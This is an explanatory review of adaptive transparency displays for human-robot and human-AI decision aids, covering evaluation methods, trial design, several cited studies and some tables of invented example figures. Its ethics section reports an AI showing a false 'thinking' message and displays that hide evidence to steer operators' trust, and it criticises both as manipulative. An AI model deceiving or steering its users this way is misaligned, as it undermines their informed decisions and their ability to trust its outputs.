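To show that adapting helps, a controller has to do better than a mixture of fixed displays. A designer can check this by plotting search time against response time, where lower is better on both. Each fixed display is one point, and straight lines from low to medium and from medium to high show what mixtures of neighbouring displays would achieve. The controller does better than these mixtures if its point is below the lines. If the medium display's point lies above a straight line from low to high, a mixture of those two is better than medium, and the designer should use that line instead.

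The invented results below, in seconds per mission, include three controllers:

| Display | Response time | Search time | Total | Search time of a mixture with the same response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low | 12 | 108 | 120 | – |
| Fixed medium | 16 | 98 | 114 | – |
| Fixed high | 36 | 83 | 119 | – |
| Controller A | 24 | 94 | 118 | 92 |
| Controller B | 24 | 87 | 111 | 92 |
| Controller C | 32 | 84 | 116 | 86 |

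To find the mixture that matches a controller's response time t, the designer calculates the share of missions that would use the high display:

q = (t − t_M) / (t_H − t_M)

Here t_M and t_H are the response times with the medium and high displays, and S_M and S_H are the search times with those displays. The mixture's search time is (1 − q)S_M + qS_H. For controllers A and B, q is (24 − 16) / (36 − 16), or 40%, so the mixture's search time is 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 83 = 92 seconds.

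Controller A falls between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. Like the real controller with ζ = 0.91, it leads to better decisions but slower responses than fixed medium transparency. However, it is 2 seconds slower than the mixture, so a designer would do better to pick the display at random. Controller B is 5 seconds faster than the mixture.

The fixed displays' averages are estimates too, so the lines are uncertain. Before concluding that a controller is below them, the researcher should calculate a confidence interval for the gap, for example by repeatedly resampling the participants.

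### Total time

Search time and response time are both in seconds, so adding them gives a second test. A mixture's total is an average of the fixed displays' totals, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. A controller meant to save time therefore has to beat the fixed display with the lowest total. In the invented example, that is the medium display, at 114 seconds, and controller B beats it by 3 seconds.

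Controller C beats the mixture but takes 2 seconds longer in total than fixed medium. It could still be the better choice if search time matters more than response time, perhaps because injuries are harmful in themselves. With these figures, C is better than all three fixed displays if a second of search time counts between about 1.1 and 4 times as much as a second of response time. Fixed medium is better below that range, and fixed high is better above it.

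Total time suits the real controller with ζ = 0.50 especially well as a test, because that controller's reward weights search time and response time equally. For the controller with ζ = 0.91, the matching score is 0.91 times the search time plus 0.09 times the response time. If a controller can't beat every fixed display on the score it was designed to improve, its model or its planning method is probably at fault.

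Akash and colleagues chart the average search and response times for all six displays but don't test their sum. A reader can add the two averages for each display, but can't use the separate error bars to work out how uncertain the total is. People who study the images carefully may have long response times and short search times, which would make the totals vary less than the separate error bars suggest. The researchers could estimate this uncertainty by calculating each participant's total for each mission.

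The chart should also have a point for ignoring the robot. Wearing heavy armour in all 15 buildings takes 105 seconds. If participants who did this took 0.70 seconds to respond in each building, the model's average for low workload, the total would be about 116 seconds. Of the invented displays, only fixed medium and controller B are clearly faster than that, so a controller could improve on a poor display and still leave people worse off than with no robot.

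### Separating good timing from variety

The lines on the chart are for a display that changes only between missions, but a controller can change it from one building to the next. Those changes may themselves renew the operator's attention or cause confusion. A controller could therefore outperform the lines because it varies the display, even if its estimates of trust and workload are wrong.

Researchers faced the same problem with systems that switch a task between manual and automatic control. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which six pilots tracked a target better when control switched every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60. Frequent switching on a fixed schedule can evidently improve performance by itself.

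Prinzel and colleagues divided 36 people into three groups of 12 to separate the effect of switching automation on and off from the effect of adapting those switches to the person. Everyone had to keep a moving target centred on a screen while listening for occasional high tones. In the adaptive group, a computer measured each person's engagement from the ratio of faster to slower brain waves in their EEG. In the condition intended to help, the computer automated the tracking when engagement rose above the person's baseline and returned it to manual control when engagement fell below.

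Each person in the second group, the yoked control, received the same switches at the same times as someone in the adaptive group. The third group received a random sequence with a similar number of switches. The adaptive group tracked the target more accurately than both other groups and reported lower workload on the NASA-TLX. Because the yoked group had the same switches, switching alone can't explain the difference.

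The groups were small, and the computer changed who did the task rather than how much information people saw. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for adaptive transparency, but the same design would be suitable for testing it.

### A better trial

In a better trial of the reconnaissance controller, each participant would begin with a practice mission that did not count. They would then complete four scored missions of 15 buildings, one with each of these displays:

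- **Adaptive:** the controller responds to the participant's choices and response times.
- **Replayed:** the display follows the exact sequence of levels that the controller chose for another participant.
- **Shuffled:** the display uses the levels from another participant's sequence in random order, so each level appears as often as it did for that person.
- **Best fixed:** the display stays at the level with the lowest total time in an earlier trial.

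The order of the missions should be counterbalanced so that each display comes first, second, third and fourth equally often. Any remaining practice or fatigue would then affect all four displays about equally.

The trial would need four sets of buildings, so that no participant searched the same buildings twice. Within each set, the gunmen, the recommendations and the robot's mistakes would be the same for everyone. Each set would appear equally often with each display, and each replayed sequence would come from someone who had searched the same set.

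Using the same set matters because the controller also responds to the robot's recommendation. If the controller shows the images mainly when the robot recommends light armour, the replayed display will too. Replaying the sequence removes only its connection to the current participant's behaviour, while shuffling it also removes its connection to the recommendations.

| Comparison | What a better result for the first display would suggest |
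|---|---|
| Adaptive and replayed | Responding to the individual operator helps |
| Replayed and shuffled | Matching the display to the recommendation and recent events helps |
| Adaptive and best fixed | The controller is worth using instead of a constant display |

If the replayed display did as well as the adaptive one and both beat the shuffled one, the designer could discard the estimates of trust and workload. A simple rule, such as showing the images only with light-armour advice, might then work just as well.

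A difference between the adaptive and replayed displays would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that well-timed changes help people or that changes timed for somebody else hinder them. Comparing both displays with the best fixed one would help show which explanation is right.

### Measuring the results

Total mission time should be the main outcome, because participants are told to finish as fast as possible. The researchers should report injuries separately, since a designer may care about them for reasons other than the delay they cause. They should set the exclusion criteria before the trial and base them on an attention test outside the task, because removing people for slow responses or frequent injuries could hide the harm that a bad display does.

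Researchers should also count how often participants accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, separately for light and heavy armour. An injury count can't replace these figures because a participant can be injured either by accepting wrong advice to wear light armour or by rejecting correct advice to wear heavy armour. The controller needs a different remedy for each mistake.

Wrong advice is uncommon, so this part of the trial determines how many participants are needed. A mission of 15 buildings has an average of 2.25 wrong recommendations to wear light armour. Suppose a better display raises the share that participants reject from 50% to 60%. By the usual formula for independent decisions, a researcher would need about 390 such recommendations with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That would take about 170 participants, compared with the 100 and 97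 in the 2020 tests. The number could be lower, because every participant would use every display, or higher, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Making the robot wrong more often would provide more data per mission, but participants might then check its advice more carefully than in normal use.

Neither the 2018 nor the 2020 tests included questionnaires, so any claim that the controllers reduced workload depends on response times. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, show how to collect several kinds of evidence in one experiment. They had 24 US Army aviators monitor lights, answer radio calls, track a target and manage fuel, with automation that could take over any of these tasks. The aviators rated their workload from 1 to 10 every 30 seconds and completed the NASA-TLX after each session. The researchers also recorded task performance,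 heart activity, pupil size and how long the aviators looked at tasks the automation was handling.

In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the system's estimate of the aviator's workload and the thresholds at which it would turn automation on or off. The panel increased workload when the workload measures were taken together (p = 0.002), but did not reliably increase trust (p = 0.098). Most experiments with decision aids have found less clear evidence of added workload. The panel may have added workload because it gave busy aviators something else to monitor, whereas an explanation shown with a recommendation can help with a decision they already have to make.

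For the reconnaissance trial, a trust questionnaire and the NASA-TLX after each mission would be enough, because a rating every 30 seconds would interrupt such short missions too often. If the adaptive display shortened response times and lowered workload ratings while participants still rejected wrong advice as often, it would probably have made the work easier. If response times fell but participants also accepted more wrong advice, they would probably have stopped checking the advice.

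## Deciding whether the display should adapt, and who should control it

An adaptive display is worth building only if some decisions need more detail than others and either the operator or the machine can identify which ones. The operator could ask for more detail, or the machine could adjust the display itself.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed display saves 4 seconds on 30% of decisions and wastes 1 second on the rest. Leaving it on saves an average of 0.5 seconds per decision, and showing it only where it helps saves 1.2. An operator who opens it on 60% of the decisions where it helps and 33% of the others uses it on about 41% of all decisions, but saves an average of only 0.49 seconds, about the same as leaving it on.

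### Letting the operator choose

Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose between low and high transparency in the two vehicle experiments described earlier. They hoped that people who had asked for information would read it more carefully and so catch more wrong advice.

In the first experiment, participants previewed each mission, rated its difficulty and chose a display before they saw the aid's advice. In the second, each mission began with the sparse display, and participants could click for more detail at any time.

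| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| Participants who always chose it | 5% | 14% |
| Hit rate, compared with fixed low transparency | Higher (d = 0.35) | Higher (d = 0.25) |
| Sensitivity, compared with either fixed display | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
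| Workload | Higher than with the fixed displays | No reliable difference |

Participants chose high transparency on 41% of missions on average, although it took no extra time to load and did not clutter the screen. In the first experiment, they chose it for missions that seemed harder, rating these 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty and the others 3.9. They chose it about as often on high-risk missions (40%) as on low-risk ones (37%), despite the larger penalty for mistakes.

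Letting operators choose the level of transparency did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. In the first experiment, their hit rate was 91%, compared with 88% for fixed low transparency, but they were also more inclined to agree with the aid. If a computer had shown the detailed display on a random 39% of missions, the hit rate would have been almost 90%.

One possible reason is that the aid can be right about a hard mission. Participants in the first experiment had to choose a display before they saw the recommendation, so they could not ask for more detail when the advice looked odd. Those in the second could, but still did no better. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that people judge difficulty and their own ability poorly, and suggest showing them an estimate of each mission's difficulty. Participants also had little to gain from choosing well, because even the fixed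 high-transparency display did not reliably improve sensitivity in either experiment alone, although it did in the researchers' pooled analysis.

An earlier vehicle study they discuss was more encouraging. Participants who could request information did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster and reported more trust than participants who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and they were about as accurate. But skipping steps would save time even for people who chose badly what to view. The study therefore shows that operators shouldn't have to page through everything, but it doesn't show that choice beats a well-designed fixed display.

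The participants who never asked for detail may matter most to designers. An operator who never presses the button effectively has a fixed sparse display, so anything operators need to catch dangerous advice should be on the screen from the start.

### Letting the operator approve the machine's changes

Control can also be shared, with the machine proposing a change and the operator accepting or refusing it. Vogl and colleagues tested this with the 24 Army aviators described earlier, but the changes affected who performed a task, not what the screen showed. In half the sessions, the system took over tasks and handed them back automatically. In the other half, it lit a switch to suggest a change and the aviator decided. The researchers tested each method with and without the panel that showed estimated workload.

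The system looked up a workload estimate for whichever of 192 task combinations was under way, rather than sensing anyone's workload. This let the researchers study handoffs without first working out how to measure workload.

Aviators who made the decision themselves showed a better understanding of the situation when questioned during pauses in the simulation, scoring about 0.84 out of 1 compared with 0.64. One question was about which tasks had been automated, which is easier to answer for someone who turned the automation on. These aviators also spent less of their looking time on the fuel task while it was automated (13% compared with 26%). The researchers interpret this as greater trust, but the aviators' trust ratings did not differ reliably.

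Their conclusion that the panel raised workload is less secure than it appears. Only two of the ten workload measures, an index of multitasking efficiency and the score for monitoring warning lights, differed reliably between sessions with and without the panel. According to the researchers' averages and scoring rule, both were better with the panel. Multitasking efficiency was about 0.80 with it and 0.63 without. NASA-TLX ratings were almost identical, at 61.0 and 61.4.

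Either the table or the interpretation seems to have a sign reversed. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such panels by default and letting pilots call them up, but they did not test a panel that pilots could call up. Someone should also resolve the sign discrepancy before a designer relies on their advice.

### Explanations that respond to reported trust

The best evidence for machine control outside the reconnaissance task comes from *Adjust for Trust*, in which Srinivasan and Thomason adapted an AI's explanations to the trust people reported. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed written cases. On each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

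The doctors' trust ratings predicted how they responded to the AI on the next problem. When they had initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then tried four changes to the AI's behaviour, each made only when trust was low or high:

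| Trust rating | What changed | Result, compared with an AI that never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | An explanation supporting the AI's answer, with a 15-second wait before the final decision | 13–31% less rejection of right answers and 10–19% better accuracy |
| Below 5 | A message that the AI was thinking, shown for 10 seconds before its answer | No clear improvement |
| Above 8 | Reasons the AI's answer might be wrong | 10–23% less acceptance of wrong answers and 8–20% better accuracy |
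| Above 8 | A 10-second wait after the AI's answer | Less misplaced reliance and better accuracy |

These results cover only problems where trust was in the stated range and the participant initially disagreed with the AI. The two tests of waiting without an explanation used only science questions.

Doctors were less accurate overall when they always saw supporting explanations than when they saw none. People did best when they saw supporting explanations while their trust was low and reasons for doubt while it was high. In most of their experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason used a simulated AI whose accuracy they controlled, but they report that the benefits carried over to a real language-model assistant.

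This is better evidence for adaptation than a comparison only with no explanations would be. But no group saw the same number of explanations at times unrelated to their trust, so some of the advantage over constant explanations could come from showing fewer. The 15-second wait may also have helped by itself. Waiting before the AI's answer did not help distrustful people, but they had no advice to think about yet.

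Another difficulty is that explanations can change trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may come from different kinds of people or problems than those in another.

The method also requires asking people about their trust after every problem, which would be tiresome in most jobs. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how people interacted with the AI, but none of their simple rules or trained models was accurate enough to identify the moments of low and high trust. The Purdue approach may have the same problem, since it infers trust from compliance alone.

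### Other signals for adaptation

A machine can check for misplaced reliance without asking operators about their trust. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone, whose automatic inspection could vary in reliability with the weather. Their system monitored when participants relied on the automatic inspection and, if it detected too much or too little trust, showed one of four kinds of cue to make them reconsider. According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, offering such cues only when needed improved both trust and team performance.

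This kind of prompt adds to a stable display without hiding anything. But to time the prompt, the system needs a good estimate of its own reliability in the current conditions. For example, a drone that can't detect that fog is obscuring its view also can't detect that the operator is relying on it too much.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* also describes Pred-RC, a method for deciding when to show a machine's confidence. It predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without seeing that confidence. Designers can check these predictions directly against what people do, so they don't need to decide whether a hidden state should be called "trust".

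Designers can also leave the choice of signal to a learning algorithm. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca and colleagues used records of past decisions to learn policies for choosing what support a person should receive. The learned policies consistently made people's decisions more accurate, but policies meant to teach people about the subject succeeded only in some cases. An operator who may one day have to work without the aid needs both accurate decisions and knowledge of the subject, so a designer should decide how much the operator's learning matters before training a policy on accuracy alone.

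The driving controller that Akash and colleagues designed adds no evidence of benefit, because they did not test it on people.

There is more evidence on machines that adapt by taking over tasks than on displays that adapt. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.50. Some of the studies compared it with doing the work by hand, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation at all. An adaptive display leaves the operator with the same tasks, so designers shouldn't expect a similar drop in workload.

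In Johnson's comparison of triggers, which is more relevant, adaptation worked best when it responded to the operator's state, and least consistently when it responded to a fall in performance. Some operators worried that the machine would take over whenever they made a mistake. A display that changed after each mistake might cause the same worry.

### A theory of withholding explanations

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a theory of when a decision aid should stop giving explanations. They propose that each explanation makes people question their own reasoning, which takes up working memory. As this load builds up, people feel less in control of their decisions and eventually stop using the aid. Margondai and Mouloua call the feeling of control "autonomy" and its loss "autonomy depletion".

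In their model, autonomy starts at 1 and grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on the level of information, I, with random variation added:

μ = 0.10 − 0.05I − 0.01I²

Autonomy tends to grow when I is below about 1.5 and shrink when it is above. At I = 1 it grows by 4% per unit of time (about 10 minutes), and at I = 4 it shrinks by 26%. A person with average working memory gives up when autonomy falls to 0.5, and people with more working memory can tolerate lower autonomy before giving up.

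The best policy in the model is to explain as fast as possible while autonomy is high and little information has built up, and to stop once the load outweighs the benefit. Margondai and Mouloua compared it with two extremes in 1,000 simulated sessions:

| Policy | Average decision quality | Simulated users who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 7.8 | 47% |
| Always explain as much as possible | 6.4 | 96% |
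| Never explain | 4.1 | 10% |

All the evidence comes from simulations. Margondai and Mouloua chose the model's parameters to suit earlier findings instead of estimating them from people's behaviour, and showed that simulated users behaved according to its equations. They say an experiment with people is under way.

The simulation also does not compare the adaptive policy with a constant, moderate level of information. Elsewhere in the article, holding I at 2 gives a decision quality of 8.4, higher than the adaptive policy's 7.8. The two figures may not be calculated the same way, but they make it uncertain whether an adaptive display beats a sensible fixed one, even within the model.

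The rule itself also has a problem. Halfway through a session, the reported cutoff for information is about 3.2 − 1.5A, where A is autonomy, so the cutoff is 1.7 for someone with full autonomy and 2.3 for someone whose autonomy has fallen to 0.6. If the machine explains until it reaches the cutoff, the person with less autonomy gets more information, when according to the theory they should get less.

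Another simulation shows how much such results depend on the model's assumptions. In *When to Trust the Machine*, Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026), again including Mouloua, simulated 24,000 people using a driving assistant. More transparency always brought trust closer to the assistant's reliability, and full transparency made decisions take only 6% longer. The model did not include autonomy that could be depleted, so nothing in it could make the simulated people give up.

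The theory may still be right about long sessions. It predicts that people given a lot of information will give up after about 25 minutes, while a reconnaissance mission involves only about two minutes of searching. To test it, researchers could have people use a detailed display for an hour and see whether they reject wrong advice less often towards the end. If they don't, there is no reason to start hiding explanations.

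### Withholding information to manage trust

An adaptive display may hide useful information based on a guess about the operator's state of mind. The operator is still responsible for the decision, even though the machine selects the evidence they see. The Purdue policy that weights search and response time equally mostly shows the sparsest display to people who probably distrust the robot, so those whose distrust is mistaken have the least chance of discovering that.

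The usual reply is that every display leaves out some information. If a fixed display doesn't include thermal images, no operator sees them, and its designer also made assumptions about what operators could handle. Nobody can read everything a machine records, so leaving something out can't be wrong in itself.

A fixed display also leaves things out, but it leaves out the same things every time, so operators can learn what is missing and accident investigators can find out what was on the screen. When an adaptive display drops images, the operator can't tell whether there is nothing to check or the controller has classified them as overloaded. Removing images to save time is also easier to defend than removing them to keep the operator's trust in the robot at a target level.

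Adding information can also be manipulative. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, people with low trust saw only arguments for the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong. The message that the AI was thinking was more manipulative because it was false. The AI did no extra reasoning during those 10 seconds. A display that adapts what it shows still shouldn't tell the operator anything untrue.

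Margondai and Mouloua raise similar concerns about their own proposal. A system that infers people's mental states could be used for surveillance or manipulation, and they suggest that users may have a right to know that the display is adapting to them. They also ask whether it is fair to show less to people with less working memory, who might then miss information relevant to their decisions.

The objection is much weaker if operators know the rule and can see the hidden information whenever they want. To test whether a controller still helps operators who know its rule, designers can explain the rule to half of the participants in a trial. If the controller helps only the other half, it probably depends on steering them in a way they would resist if they knew about it.

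### New operators, new tasks and a changed aid

A controller that helped people in one experiment may not help others. Srinivasan and Thomason chose their cutoffs of 5 and 8 from earlier participants' ratings on the same tasks. A new user who rates every machine 4 would see supporting explanations on every problem, much like the group that always saw them. Comparing each rating with the person's own usual rating might work better, but establishing that usual rating would take time.

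Changes to the aid can be just as disruptive, because a reward that suits the present reconnaissance robot would be wrong for a much more reliable one. A designer can watch for such a change by counting correct recommendations. If the robot were still right 70% of the time, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting 27 or more out of 30 recommendations right. The 30 recommendations from two missions could therefore reveal an improvement to 90%, as long as someone records whether each one was right.

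When the task or the operators change, records from the old system can help a designer screen new policies before anyone uses them. Singh and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including one that gives more weight to recorded decisions in which the old system did what the new policy would do. This method can't evaluate a display that the old system never showed.

In their simulated spacecraft landing, two such methods correctly ranked the policies within each of two groups, but both rated a policy that actually scored 119 above one from the other group that scored 139. Such rankings are good enough for discarding bad policies, but the designer still has to test the remaining ones on people.

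### Practical safeguards

Operators should be able to open any hidden information with one action, and the controller should not close it again during the same decision. Their requests are also useful for checking the controller's timing. If operators often reopen the thermal images just after the controller removes them, it is probably removing them at the wrong time.

Each item should have a permanent place on the screen. When the controller hides the images, their space can stay empty or hold a button for opening them, so that the recommendation doesn't move and the operator doesn't have to search for it. The display should change between decisions, because otherwise an item may disappear while the operator is reading it.

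The screen should also show which level of detail is on and why, in a few words such as "images hidden: low time". Johnson recommends showing the current mode and preferably the reason for it. Johnson also found that trust developed better when operators understood a change and could quickly override it. One of the pooled studies found that people distrusted automation that changed too often or without a clear reason.

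When the controller is unsure, it should keep the default, which would normally be the best fixed display from earlier trials. Let p be the chance that a proposed change is right for this operator. If a right change saves G seconds, a wrong one wastes L, and getting used to any change takes K, the controller should change the display only when:

p > (L + K) / (G + L)

If G and L are both 2 seconds and K, the time it takes to get used to a change, is half a second, p has to be above 62.5%. If K is 1.5 seconds, p has to be above 87.5%, and the display will rarely change.

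This rule works only if the controller measures its own uncertainty well, and the Purdue model usually puts the probability of high trust close to 1 after a single acceptance. The controller should therefore also return to the default display when the model predicts an operator's choices poorly, or when versions of the model fitted to different samples of participants favor different displays. New operators should also start with the default and keep it until the controller has enough of their decisions to predict their next ones more accurately than the average across all operators would.
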